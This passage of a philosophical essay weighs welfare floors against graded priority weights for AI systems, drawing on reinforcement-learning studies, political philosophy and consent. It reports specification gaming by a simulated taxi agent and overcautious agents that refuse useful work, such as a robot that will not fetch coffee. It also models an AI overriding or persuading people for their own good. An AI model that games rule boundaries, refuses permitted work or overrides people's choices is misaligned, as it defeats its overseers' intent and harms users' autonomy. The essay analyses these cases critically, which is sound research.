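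A constraint also keeps the jump. If the only plans are (50 − 1/k, 90) and (50, 60), a floor of 50 excludes the first, however large k is. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the system can reach the harm-bounded optimum by maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. If the AI can choose between the two plans at random, and the floor applies to expected welfare, keeping Ana at 50 takes an extra weight of at least 30k − 1, or nearly 30 million when k is a million. A floor is therefore equivalent to an extra weight that is as large as needed to keep a person at the floor, and zero for anyone who would clear it without the extra weight.

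Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on data from 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how well different training methods would serve them. Maximising total welfare, following the lottery, and learning from everyone's pooled ratings (the standard method) each left some people worse off than random responses would have. Harm-bounded alignment kept everybody at or above the chosen floor. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because of a small number of people who were hard to satisfy. "Welfare" here means a person's estimated preferences over 15 features of a response, averaged over many responses, so the experiment shows that the method works, but keeping people above this floor falls far short of guaranteeing them a decent life.

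### Graded weights with one parameter

Designers who prefer weights that fall as welfare rises can use the Atkinson family, in which a parameter γ sets how quickly the weights fall. The objective is the sum of people's utilities when γ is 0 and their product when γ is 1. As γ rises further, it approaches a rule on which only the lowest utility matters.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) apply the family to how many clarifying questions a chatbot should ask before it answers. Questions take users' time, but a chatbot that asks none has to guess from what most people like, which serves people with unusual tastes badly.

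One test used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The chatbot had to work out which kinds were among each person's top two. Each user started with 10 points and lost 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. Asking four questions was best when γ was 0, nine when it was 5, and all ten when it was 10. After ten questions, every user has 7 points. After four, a user has 8.8 if the chatbot guesses the rest correctly, but only 6.8 if it makes two mistakes. Asking more questions therefore works better as γ rises and the formula gives more weight to badly served users.

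In Park and colleagues' theoretical model, the best number of questions for a chatbot to ask can first increase and then fall to zero as aversion to inequality (γ) rises. A question lowers a user's utility as much as a wrong guess, so asking about everything leaves all users with nothing. When only the lowest utility matters, the chatbot should guess the exact opposite of what the least likely type of user wants, because somebody has to get a completely wrong answer and this makes that person as rare as possible. A rule meant to protect the worst-off user therefore leads the chatbot to choose the answers that suit her least. Designers who use a very steep curve in place of a floor could get similarly unexpected results.

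Graded weights can also apply to something other than welfare. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should increase people's long-term power to pursue a wide variety of goals, using a formula averse to inequality and risk. They cautiously suggest that this could be safer than maximising utility directly. Such an AI would not need to decide which life is best for Ben, but it would have a reason to expand his options however many he already had, whether or not he asked.

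### Strict priority in reinforcement learning

Engineers have to balance objectives, such as a car's safety and speed, more often than they have to balance the interests of different people. Many use a lexicographic order, which gives some objectives strict priority over others. *LPPG-RL* (2025) traces the use of lexicographic orders in reinforcement learning to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári.

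In the thresholded version, each objective has a level τ that counts as enough. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the expected value Q of an objective with min(τ, Q). This is the same cap as in min(w, 50), the rule under which Ben's gain doesn't count, but here the cap is only one step in the comparison. If the first objective were people's welfare up to 50 and the second were their total welfare, the agent would give the first strict priority and use Ben's gain to break ties.

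No single score can reproduce such an order on a continuous scale, but *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) notes that one can when the quantities come in whole units. One unit of the more important objective must then outweigh the largest possible change in everything else. Suppose an AI records shortfalls to the nearest tenth of a point for a million people, each of whom can have a surplus of up to 50 points. A weight of just over 500 million on each point of shortfall would be enough. This gives designers the single number they need for training, but the smallest recorded shortfall still outweighs all possible gains above the floor combined.

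An AI can also reason consistently about risk without a single score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which drops the continuity condition from expected utility theory and keeps the others. An agent that meets the remaining conditions compares gambles by a list of expected utilities, starting with the first entry and moving to the next only to break a tie. Strict priority is therefore coherent, and objections to it must rest on the decisions it leads to.

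*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for putting moral requirements on a higher level than users' instructions. It describes a robot that refuses to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving might kill someone and "do not kill" comes first. According to the paper, such constraints can still work in vaguer situations if surrounding systems can bring the robot to a safe state. That would help the robot stop safely, but it does not settle how small a risk has to be before the robot may drive.

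### Adding some tolerance

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a small example of how strict selection works and how to relax it. An agent has three possible actions:

| Action | Expected rule violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

The strict rule picks a. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent keeps every action within 0.3 of the fewest violations and takes the one with the highest reward, which is c. Alcaraz points out that tolerance also protects against errors in learning. A strict agent could reject an option worth 0.998 in favour of one worth 0.999 only because it had not finished learning their values. Measurement errors cause the same problem for a strict welfare floor.

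This kind of tolerance avoids the circular preferences described earlier, because the AI compares every option with the best one available. But its choice can depend on options it would not take. In the earlier example, three plans left Ana 0, 0.4 or 0.8 short and Ben at 60, 70 or 80 respectively. An AI with a tolerance of 0.5 chooses the plan that takes Ben to 70. If the plan with no shortfall becomes unavailable, the AI switches to the one that takes Ben to 80.

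A fixed threshold avoids this as long as some option reaches it. If none does, the agent takes the best available option, so it always reaches a decision, unlike an AI with a constraint it cannot satisfy. Alcaraz worries, however, that the threshold's level "may be somewhat arbitrary", which is also the first part of the objection to the hybrid.

Alcaraz also found that agents can exploit the point at which a rule stops applying. A simulated taxi had to obey a speed limit, except when it was running late with a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait for evening before picking anyone up, and so drove fast without breaking the rule. The hybrid lets an AI rearrange a person's life uninvited only when she is below 50. If the AI's objective rewarded the large improvements it could make below that line, the AI might learn to let her slip to 49.

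### Thresholds against smooth curves

Some researchers have compared thresholds with smooth curves directly. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, trained agents on four simple grid-world tasks in which they had to reach a goal without doing damage. One agent gave priority to a safety threshold. Another used a smooth function that penalises losses more and more steeply and gives gains less and less weight. Higher scores are better:

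| Task | Threshold, during learning | Smooth, during learning | Threshold, after learning | Smooth, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 36 | 36 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | 43 | 43 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | 40 | 4.36 |

The smooth agent did better in three tasks while it was learning. The threshold agent largely ignored its main task until it had learned to be safe enough, and sometimes it stopped doing anything useful because every action that would finish the task seemed too risky. It behaved much like an AI that uses all its resources to eliminate the last small chance that someone will fall below the floor.

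In Sokoban, the threshold agent did far better. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. The smooth agent's average score suggests that it usually took this route, because a large enough reward made up for the damage. When Smith and colleagues made the safety signal ten times stronger, the smooth agent also scored 40. When they made it ten times weaker, both agents scored about −4. Neither design did well when it was badly calibrated, so the threshold has to be in the right place and the curve on the right scale.

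These are old results from very small environments, and the methods have improved since. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) reported in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier lexicographic methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. *LPPG-RL* avoids much of the tuning its predecessors needed. Even with better training methods, designers still have to decide how much welfare is enough.

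Designers can also combine a threshold with a smooth penalty. *AETDICE* (2026) adds to a simulated robot's objective a penalty that grows as the robot's safety score falls further below a threshold. In one setting this cut the share of falls from 21.3 to 1.7 per cent. The method resembles philosophical designs that give extra but finite weight to benefits below the floor. It does not rule out falls, and an AI with such an objective would leave a person below the floor if the gains elsewhere were large enough.

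### Enough on every dimension

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should satisfice rather than optimise. They define satisficing as meeting several thresholds at once, without letting a surplus on one make up for a shortfall on another and without pursuing any objective to the extreme. To set the thresholds, they use the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram of the space between a social foundation, below which people lack essentials, and an ecological ceiling on the use of the planet. An AI that caused mass unemployment would fail this standard however much it improved health.

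O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI with this aim than from one that maximises economic growth. This is plausible for an AI that stops once it has met the thresholds. But an AI that tried to make sure it met them could always look for another precaution, as an AI with a strict welfare floor would. O'Neill and colleagues also recommend caps on resource use, but these would not protect people's liberty, and neither would a cap on spending for the floor. They prefer AI tools that people control to autonomous agents, so they are not proposing to put an AI in charge of the floor.

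In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) distinguish between checking whether everybody has enough, which requires only the actual distribution, and checking whether the worst-off person is doing as well as possible, which also requires knowing what else could have happened. A satisficing target is therefore easy to audit, but it cannot guide an AI when no option meets all the thresholds, or when several do. O'Neill and colleagues deny that satisficing means stopping once people have the minimum, but their definition does not rank outcomes inside the Doughnut, so it gives the AI no reason to raise Ben from 51 to 81 if doing so would cross no boundary.

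Hertweck and colleagues add that real systems always miss their targets to some extent, and that it matters who is affected. Suppose two AI systems each leave one person in a hundred below 50, with equal shortfalls, but in the second system all of these people belong to the same minority. A strict floor and a prioritarian sum could each give the two systems the same score. Designers who think the second system is worse need to check separately whether shortfalls are concentrated in one group, whichever formula they use.

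*LPPG-RL* and the Doughnut leave the main objectives to the designer, whereas *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to the answers of language models. Secondary aims such as harmlessness need only reach a threshold while the model generates a response. In a test, GPT-4 judged about 90 per cent of responses harmless when they scored above −12 on a harmlessness measure. The other tenth passed the threshold without being harmless because the score was imperfect. A welfare floor would have the same weakness if the AI had to estimate welfare.

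### What people choose

People often favour floors in rules they must live under. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups of five students and reported the results in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. Each group discussed four rules for distributing income: maximise the average, maximise the lowest income, maximise the average subject to a floor, or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The students knew that their choice would affect their pay, but not which income class a random draw would put them in. More than three quarters of the groups chose the average with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

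This is evidence against the negative thesis, since the winning rule counts every gain above the floor. It is weaker evidence about the threshold itself. Groups that wanted a floor had to agree on an amount and evidently found this manageable, but nobody offered them a prioritarian curve. They were also dividing money, which buys less welfare as people get richer, so a floor in money can make sense even to someone who weights all welfare equally.

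*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off member of a group or maximise the group's total. Participants who did not know their own position in the group chose to help the worst off more often than those who did, and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it affected them. They also mentioned fairness more often. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference in choices.

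Both a floor and a prioritarian curve can favour the worst off, so this result does not help designers choose between them. A more useful experiment would offer people two rules that treat someone at 49 the same way and differ only in how they treat someone at 51. Even if a large majority chose the floor, that would make the line legitimate without justifying it to Ben, as would a vote on the floor's level.

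### Firm lines in the laboratories' documents

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude may not weigh these constraints against other considerations. They limit only Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. A welfare floor is different because people can remain below it even if an AI does nothing wrong.

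When a person's welfare conflicts with her autonomy, the constitution mostly relies on judgement. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh the two and generally err on the side of autonomy. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly combines rules that no user or developer can override with guidance for ordinary cases. Under it, a model should point out problems with a user's plan but respect the user's final decision.

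The closest thing to a floor in Anthropic's document is a rule for emergencies. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information without being asked, even if the business that deployed it has told it to stick to other topics. The person is still free to ignore this help.

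## Does removing the line reduce freedom?

When Claude gives a user the number of an ambulance service, the user can decide not to call it. Defenders of the hybrid want a far more capable AI to leave people the same kind of choice, and they may fear that removing the line at 50 would take it away. This fear has some basis, because designs that count gains above the floor give the AI a reason to improve lives that are already good, and the easiest way to do that may be to overrule the people living them.

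However, people could lose freedom to such an AI in two ways. The AI might take Cleo's boat and sell it to pay for Ana's treatment. Cleo would then lose the freedom to keep what she has when others could make better use of it. Or the AI might leave her the boat but, for her own good, secretly arrange for her to fall out with a friend who is bad for her. She would then lose the freedom to run her own life without uninvited intervention.

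A target can threaten one of these freedoms without threatening the other. Taxes take people's money but let them decide how to live. An AI with more resources than it could use wouldn't need Cleo's boat, but it might still interfere with her friendships.

### Patterns and interference

The philosopher Robert Nozick's best-known argument concerns the freedom to keep what one has. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick invites readers to imagine whatever distribution of money they think just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. He ends up $250,000 richer, and the distribution no longer matches the one they chose. To maintain the original distribution, someone must stop people from spending their money as they like or keep taking it from those who receive it. The introductory series Essential Scholars (2023) quotes Nozick's conclusion that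 no principle requiring a particular distribution can last without "continuous interference with people's lives".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reads this mainly as a charge of inconsistency. If the fans had a right to their money under the favoured pattern, it is hard to see why they had no right to give it to Chamberlain. The philosopher Hillel Steiner said more sharply that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

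Steiner's remark applies to the strict hybrid too. Its designers tell Cleo that her life above 50 is her own, but strict priority lets the AI use up her surplus and restrict her liberty in order to remove ever smaller risks to others. But a floor that requires help only for people who have fallen below it would interfere much less than a full ranking of outcomes. Suppose everyone starts at 60, and after a year of trading, gambling and giving things away, some people are at 55 and others at 70. Nobody is below 50, so an AI that follows this floor does nothing. An AI that maximised the sum of square roots would have a reason to move welfare from the people at 70 to the people at 55, and to do it again after the next year's trading.

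The difference is smaller in practice, because redistribution usually wastes something. If moving a point from someone at 70 to someone at 55 wasted more than about a tenth of it, the prioritarian AI would not move it. But a more capable AI would probably waste less, and so would find more transfers worth making.

### Cohen's reply

The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered Nozick in 1977. In a revised version, *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (1995) describes his aim as refuting Nozick's major argument against socialism. His main reply, as Jonathan Wolff explains in the British Academy's *Gerald Allan Cohen*, is that a distribution of property is already a distribution of liberty. If Cleo owns the boat, Ana is not free to use it without Cleo's permission. Giving the boat to Ana moves freedom from Cleo to Ana, and may leave no less of it overall.

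Nozick can avoid this by defining freedom as being free to do what one has a right to do. Since Ana has no right to Cleo's boat, she loses no freedom when the police keep her off it. But Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, points out that a defender of patterns can use the same definition. If people have a right to make only those transfers that preserve the pattern, preventing other transfers takes away no freedom either. Nobody can argue for a theory of property from a definition of freedom that already assumes it. Bader argues that on a definition that doesn't assume such a theory, enforcing any distribution, including the one Nozick favours, restricts somebody's freedom.

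Nozick also argues that taking the results of someone's labour amounts to taking hours from her life, which makes those who take them part-owners of her. This argument has less force when an AI does most of the work. If the AI builds a clinic with its own robots and gives Ana a place in it, it doesn't take hours from anyone's life.

Cohen's reply works well enough for boats, but not for self-direction. When the AI ends Cleo's friendship for her own good, no other person gains the control she loses. The closest a welfarist can come to Cohen's reply is to say that Cleo herself may be freer later, as she might be if the AI got her off a drug. This is sometimes true, but many improvements in welfare don't make a person freer later.

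Someone can consistently accept Cohen's view about property and still object to an AI that runs people's lives. Cohen came to reject self-ownership, the principle that people have full rights over themselves and their powers. According to the British Academy memoir, he thought people could reject it and still oppose slavery, favour autonomy and object to treating a person merely as a means. The AI could therefore be allowed to take much of Cleo's surplus for Ana's benefit but not to choose Cleo's friends.

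### A model of uninvited intervention

A small model can show what happens to self-direction when designers replace the line with weights. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the AI intervenes uninvited when the weighted gain to a person is greater than a fixed cost c, which stands for what is bad about overriding her. If her welfare is w and the AI could add G points, it intervenes when

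g(w + G) − g(w) > c

Let g be the square root function and c be 2. If the AI can add 36 points to anyone's welfare, the weighted gain is 2.22 for Ana, 2.19 for Ben and 1.82 for Cleo, so it overrides Ana and Ben but not Cleo. If it can add 45 points, Cleo's weighted gain rises to 2.22, and the AI overrides all three.

Now let g(w) = 15(1 − e^(−w/20)) and let c be 1. This function rises towards 15 but never reaches it, which limits how much any improvement can be worth. For a person at w, the limit is 15e^(−w/20), which is 1.29 for Ana, 1.17 for Ben and 0.26 for Cleo. The limit falls to 1 at a welfare level of about 54, and the AI overrides nobody above that level, however large the gain.

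| Points the AI can add | Square root, c = 2: overrides everyone below | Bounded function, c = 1: overrides everyone below |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 50.5 |
| 45 | 105 | 51.9 |
| 100 | 576 | 54.0 |
| no limit | no limit | 54.2 |

When the weighting function has no upper bound, the zone in which people are free shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, and no level of welfare protects a person permanently. This is true of both the logarithm and the square root. Designs that count every point above the floor at full weight do worse still, because once the AI can add more than c points to a good life, it overrides everyone above the floor at once. The designers could raise c whenever the AI improved. Under the square root, keeping the cut-off at 50 would mean raising c from 2.2 to 5.2 as the AI went from adding 36 points to adding 100. But they would then be choosing c to protect a line at 50,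 which welfarists wanted to remove.

In the model, a smooth weighting function also produces a sharp cut-off in what the AI does. With the bounded function and 36 points to add, the AI overrides Ana at 49 and leaves Ben alone at 51, just as it would under the hybrid. The position of the cut-off depends on c, which somebody has to choose. Raising c by a tenth lowers the limit of 54.2 by about two points. Welfarists who call the floor arbitrary therefore face the same charge if they use a curve. Their best answer is the one already given for the floor on the basis of moral uncertainty, that a mistake near the cut-off matters little.

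The bounded function protects Cleo only because it makes her gains count for almost nothing. No improvement in her life could be worth as much as five points for Ana. The steeper Atkinson curves have the same drawback to some degree. If designers use one function both to value gains and to decide when to intervene, they must choose between counting large gains to well-off people and leaving those people free.

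They could instead let the loss of self-direction grow with the size of the intervention. Suppose each point that the AI adds uninvited causes a loss of 0.0707. Under the square root, a further point is worth more than that to someone below 50 and less to someone above. The AI would raise Ana to 50 and stop, and it would never interfere with Ben or Cleo, however capable it became. A smooth curve with a constant loss per point would reproduce the hybrid's rule about intervention exactly. This version makes sense if larger benefits require larger intrusions. But a more capable AI could often do more good with the same intrusion, and a fixed loss per intervention describes that case better. For example, one injection without consent might add sixty healthy years, and it would override the person no more than an injection that added one.

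### A rule the AI cannot reinterpret

Even if nothing changes at 50, one can still defend the line as a limit on the AI's discretion. Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves somebody to judge each case afterwards. Every speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. Societies accept this partly because drivers know what is allowed and the police have less to decide. Similarly, "do not intervene above 50" leaves an AI less to decide than "intervene when the benefit is worth the cost".

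In the model, Ben can't tell whether the AI will leave him alone even if he knows g and c, because that also depends on how much the AI could improve his life, which perhaps only the AI can estimate. John Rawls answered Nozick that in a just society, taxes and transfers are foreseeable and involve no "unannounced and unpredictable interferences" with what people expect to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Nozick's behalf that a system designed to maximise the lifetime incomes of the worst off would have to keep changing as people's needs, opportunities and knowledge changed in unforeseen ways. An unbounded weighting rule makes this problem worse, because each more capable version of the AI would override people whom the previous one had left alone. With the bounded function, everyone above 54.2 could rely on every version leaving them alone.

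A rule also lets someone other than the AI make the decision. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and their candidates include individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions. A legislature could debate whether an AI may intervene below 50, but it could hardly debate millions of separate judgements about whether a benefit justified intervening.

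This defence is weaker for welfare than for speed, which the police can measure. If the AI has a strong reason to improve Ben's life and some freedom in estimating his welfare, it may put him at 49, so it still has discretion in how it measures. A tighter rule would let the AI act uninvited only under conditions that outsiders can check, such as when someone is unconscious, or starving and unable to speak. But this would be a list of emergencies rather than a floor of welfare, and it would leave out Ana, who is merely too dispirited to ask.

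An AI might also fail to follow the rule. Gabriel notes that many moral theories treat rights as constraints on pursuing good outcomes, and that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent that learns by following an optimisation function will respect them. The most promising technique he mentions, constrained optimisation, requires designers to specify every constraint fully in advance, and even then agents tend to respect the constraints only approximately. A simple line is easier to specify than a balance of costs and benefits, but an AI might still follow it only approximately.

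The argument from discretion supports a line for deciding when an AI may intervene uninvited more than it supports a line for deciding who gets priority. When Ana and Ben both want the last hospital bed, published weights would restrict the AI's choice about as well as a published floor would, because a weighting function is also a rule.

### Being left unassessed

A line might also spare people above it from being measured. In a 2011 article, the philosopher Ian Carter asks why people are owed equal respect when they differ in their powers of reasoning and self-control. He answers that anyone with at least a minimum of these powers is entitled to "opacity respect", which means that others should treat her as opaque and refrain from assessing how strong her powers are.

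A defender of the hybrid could apply the idea to welfare. The AI needs to know that Cleo is above 50, but not whether she is at 81 or 91, or how much better her life would be with different friends. An AI with a graded design would need to know both. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring people's motivations from their computer use, warns that users may dislike being "perceived" by an AI. The discomfort may be greater when the system's insights read as critical or judgemental, and an AI that ranked lives by how well they were going would produce many such insights.

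Measuring welfare has drawbacks even when nobody feels judged. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for people's well-being, takes seriously the objection that tracking users' welfare over time could encourage surveillance. It recommends collecting as little information as possible, with users' consent and privacy safeguards. It also points out that companies already optimise for signals such as engagement, which can have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits.

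But Carter's argument fits a welfare floor badly. The minimum in his argument is a level of agency, and a miserable person can be a fully capable agent. On Carter's reasoning, she too has a claim to be left unexamined, even though the floor is supposed to help her. Enforcing a floor also requires watching people above it. The AI must keep checking on Ben to notice when he falls from 51 to 49, and on Cleo too, because she could lose 32 points in one evening of gambling.

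The remaining difference is how much the AI has to know about people. An AI with a threshold could look only for signs that someone's life was going very badly, much as a smoke alarm detects a fire without recording what else goes on in the house. A graded design needs to estimate how well each person's life is going for everyone whose interests it weighs. But its designers could reduce the difference by having the AI assess only people who ask for help or accept an offer of it.

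### Can welfarists count freedom?

Welfarists may answer that the model is unfair to them, because freedom is part of welfare. Davies reads John Stuart Mill's case for liberty this way. For Mill, a life a person chooses for herself is better for her than one somebody else has chosen.

This does little for Cleo if self-direction is just added to the other parts of welfare, since a capable enough AI can provide gains that outweigh its loss. But welfarists can instead hold that a person's welfare can't exceed, say, 60 unless she runs her own life. No uninvited intervention could then benefit Cleo, whose welfare is already 81, whatever else it gave her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a related view, that nothing adds to the value of a person's life unless she endorses it.

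This is the strongest welfarist reply, since it protects people like Cleo without setting a floor or abandoning welfarism. But an AI that is good at persuasion could rearrange Cleo's life first and win her endorsement afterwards, so the designers would need a test for whether her endorsement was genuine. The protection also depends on a disputed claim about what makes lives go well. Many accounts of welfare imply that someone would be better off in a life the AI had chosen if it made her happier, healthier and better loved, even if she mildly resented it.

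Welfarists who give up the claim that freedom is part of welfare can still give it a weight of its own, as the cost c does. They are then no longer strict welfarists, but they can still add up everything that matters. Bader's article is relevant to this reply too, because Bader distinguishes treating liberty as a good to promote from treating it as a claim to respect. If it is a good to promote, its value depends on the value of what people are free to do, so taking away a worthless option does little harm. The AI could then stop Cleo from spending every evening on a game she will regret, with almost no loss in the value of her freedom.

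An AI that promotes freedom could also override one person to prevent others from being overridden. Suppose Ben's neighbour controls the lives of two relatives, and would stop if the AI forced Ben, who has done nothing wrong, to move house. If each person's loss of self-direction counts as a loss of 2, forcing Ben to move reduces the total loss from 4 to 2. An AI that respected Ben's freedom as a claim would not force him to move, however large the reduction. Defenders of the hybrid seem to want freedom of this kind, but no value of c can provide it, because a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh c.

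An appeal to claims needs an argument for which actions people have a claim to perform, and that argument can't assume its own answer. Price and Vold observe that people have lost the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants, and that these losses count as progress. All three practices harm other people, so a claim over one's own life could exclude them, which makes it more plausible than a claim to a general freedom to do as one likes.

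### Scheffler's prerogative

Designers could also try to protect freedom without a line by adding permissions to a graded target. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which lets each person give her own interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. If the extra weight is M, she has to bring about the best outcome only if others would gain more than M times what she would lose.

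Such prerogatives would protect the freedom to keep what one has, provided the AI had to respect them when it moved resources. With the square root as the weighting function and no prerogative, the AI could take up to 11.8 points from Cleo to give Ana ten. With M at 3, it could take only about 4. Ana and Ben would have prerogatives too, so nobody would gain or lose protection by crossing a line. The value of M would need a justification, but a slightly different M would only slightly change what Cleo could keep.

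The prerogative does less to protect self-direction. It permits Cleo to live as she likes even when another life would be impartially better, but it doesn't forbid the AI to change her life for her. That would require what Scheffler calls an agent-centred restriction, which forbids an act even when it would lead to a better outcome. Scheffler accepts prerogatives but doubts that anyone has found a good rationale for restrictions. The lack of a restriction matters less when two people's projects conflict, because the person who would interfere usually has her own life to get on with. An AI whose only aim is to improve people's lives has no such reason to hold back, so its designers would have to add the restriction.

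### Separate rules for help and for permission

The designers could use graded weights to decide whom to help and a consent requirement to decide when the AI may intervene in someone's life. The AI would look for ways to help each person and tell her about them. It would then set aside any she had not accepted and choose among the rest by their weighted value.

Suppose the AI can again raise Ana by 1 point, Ben by 5 or Cleo by 20. Under the square root function, these gains are worth 0.07, 0.34 and 1.05, so the AI offers to help Cleo first. If she declines, it offers to help Ben. Every gain counts, the ranking has no jump, and people keep control of their lives however capable the AI becomes. Ben also learns about treatments he has never heard of. This arrangement removes the conflict in the model because the function that values Cleo's gains no longer determines whether the AI may impose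 them.

The consent requirement has to apply only to interventions for a person's own good. If it covered everything that affects a person, Cleo could veto any loss, and the AI could never move resources from her to Ana. Designers would need other rules, perhaps including a prerogative, for conflicts between people.

Consent also gives less protection when the AI benefits from obtaining it. An AI that scores higher when people accept its help has a reason to persuade them to accept, and to describe the options in ways that encourage this. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which a person's consent allows systems to limit her later choices in areas far from the one she agreed to. Cleo might let the AI manage her diary, and find a few years later that it also determined whom she met and which jobs she heard about. Asking for separate permission for each purpose,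 with an expiry date, would reduce this risk, but people would be asked more often.

*Position* recommends something similar for language models that push back against users for the sake of their well-being. Users would choose how much pushback they wanted, see brief reasons for it, and be able to overrule or reduce it. *Position* concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. This seems right, if only because someone still has to decide which choices to offer and how to describe them.

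Some options may be too strange for anyone to consent to. Conitzer's ants could not have agreed to an antifungal, because they did not know what a fungus was. In another story, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and never alter it, but otherwise protect the ants as they see fit. The humans also fill other planets with laboratories, and the ants never learn that those planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have wanted to spread to them, even if it meant slightly different anthills. Similarly, people left undisturbed in a protected zone without communication would miss choices they might have welcomed.

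When people can't understand how the AI would do something, it could still ask what outcomes they want. Someone who doesn't understand a treatment can still say that she wants her pain to stop and her personality to stay the same. Patients already consent to operations in roughly this way. But the less a person understands, the more her consent resembles a general grant of authority, and the more she depends on the AI to interpret it honestly.

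### Whether consent makes the floor unnecessary

The hybrid lets the AI act below 50 without being asked because some people in trouble don't ask. Offering help solves part of this problem, since Ana may be too dispirited to seek help but still able to accept it. If the AI offers help at every level of welfare, it doesn't need a line to decide when to offer it.

A consent requirement needs an exception for people who can neither ask nor answer, such as infants, people with advanced dementia and people who are unconscious. But a welfare floor makes the exception for the wrong people. If Cleo is unconscious and bleeding after an accident, the AI should treat her even if her life as a whole still rates well above 50. If someone whose welfare is 30 understands a treatment and refuses it, her low welfare does not show that someone else should decide for her. Doctors generally treat unconscious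 patients in an emergency and respect a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when she will die without it.

Permission, then, depends on whether a person can make the decision in question. This capacity also comes in degrees, and someone who narrowly fails a test of it could complain much as Ben does. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 reduces the problem by making the test specific to each decision. A person may be able to decide where to live but unable to manage her investments. She lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice. This kind of line is still rough, but it is more clearly relevant to permission than a level of welfare is, because it concerns whether there is a decision for the AI to respect.

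Requiring consent does not guarantee help as the floor did. In the example with three offers, the AI turned to Cleo first, and Ana's one-point gain was worth less than a tenth of Cleo's. If resources were scarce and opportunities like Cleo's kept arising, Ana might wait indefinitely for an offer she would gladly have accepted. Designers who want to prevent this have to give extra weight to benefits below 50 or set aside resources for them. Either rule would govern what the AI offers, without permitting it to impose anything.

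### People who refuse

Suppose the AI offers Ana a treatment that would take her from 49 to 85, and she understands the offer but refuses it. The strict hybrid allows the AI to treat her anyway, but if consent is required, the AI can only keep the offer open. If a million people are below 50 and one in a hundred refuses help, 10,000 people stay below 50 when the AI could have helped them. Welfarists can reasonably count this as a serious loss.

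Some of these people will refuse because of fear, false information or pressure from a partner, and others because years of hardship have taught them to expect little. The AI can address several of these causes without overriding anyone. It can correct false information, offer a different treatment, speak to a woman when her husband is not in the room, or ask again later. But an AI that kept asking could wear down almost anybody, so the designers would need to limit how often it asked, unless the person's circumstances had changed. A parent refusing on behalf of a child is a different case, because the parent's consent is not the child's.

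People could also authorise the AI in advance to overrule them. Cleo, on a good day, might ask it to block her gambling account whenever she had lost a certain amount. She would then be bound by her own decision, which is easier to defend than being bound by the AI's. She may later change her mind, however, and an arrangement she could never cancel would be another case of the autonomy trap. A waiting period of a few weeks would prevent her from cancelling on impulse but still let her end the arrangement.

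Designers who find it unbearable to leave lucid people in misery could keep a very low floor for overriding refusals. In the model with the bounded function, a cost of 10 would let the AI override refusals only from people below about 8, and only if it could improve their lives enough. With a cost of 15 or more, it would respect every refusal, because no gain to anyone with a welfare level above zero could be worth that much. Someone at 7.9 could make the same complaint about a floor at 8 that Ben makes about the floor at 50, except that this person would object to being helped. The lower floor would affect far fewer people, but they would include some of those with the most considered reasons to refuse, such as a dying patient who has had enough of treatment. If the designers respect that patient's refusal, the AI can guarantee that everyone is offered help, but not that everyone will reach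 the floor.
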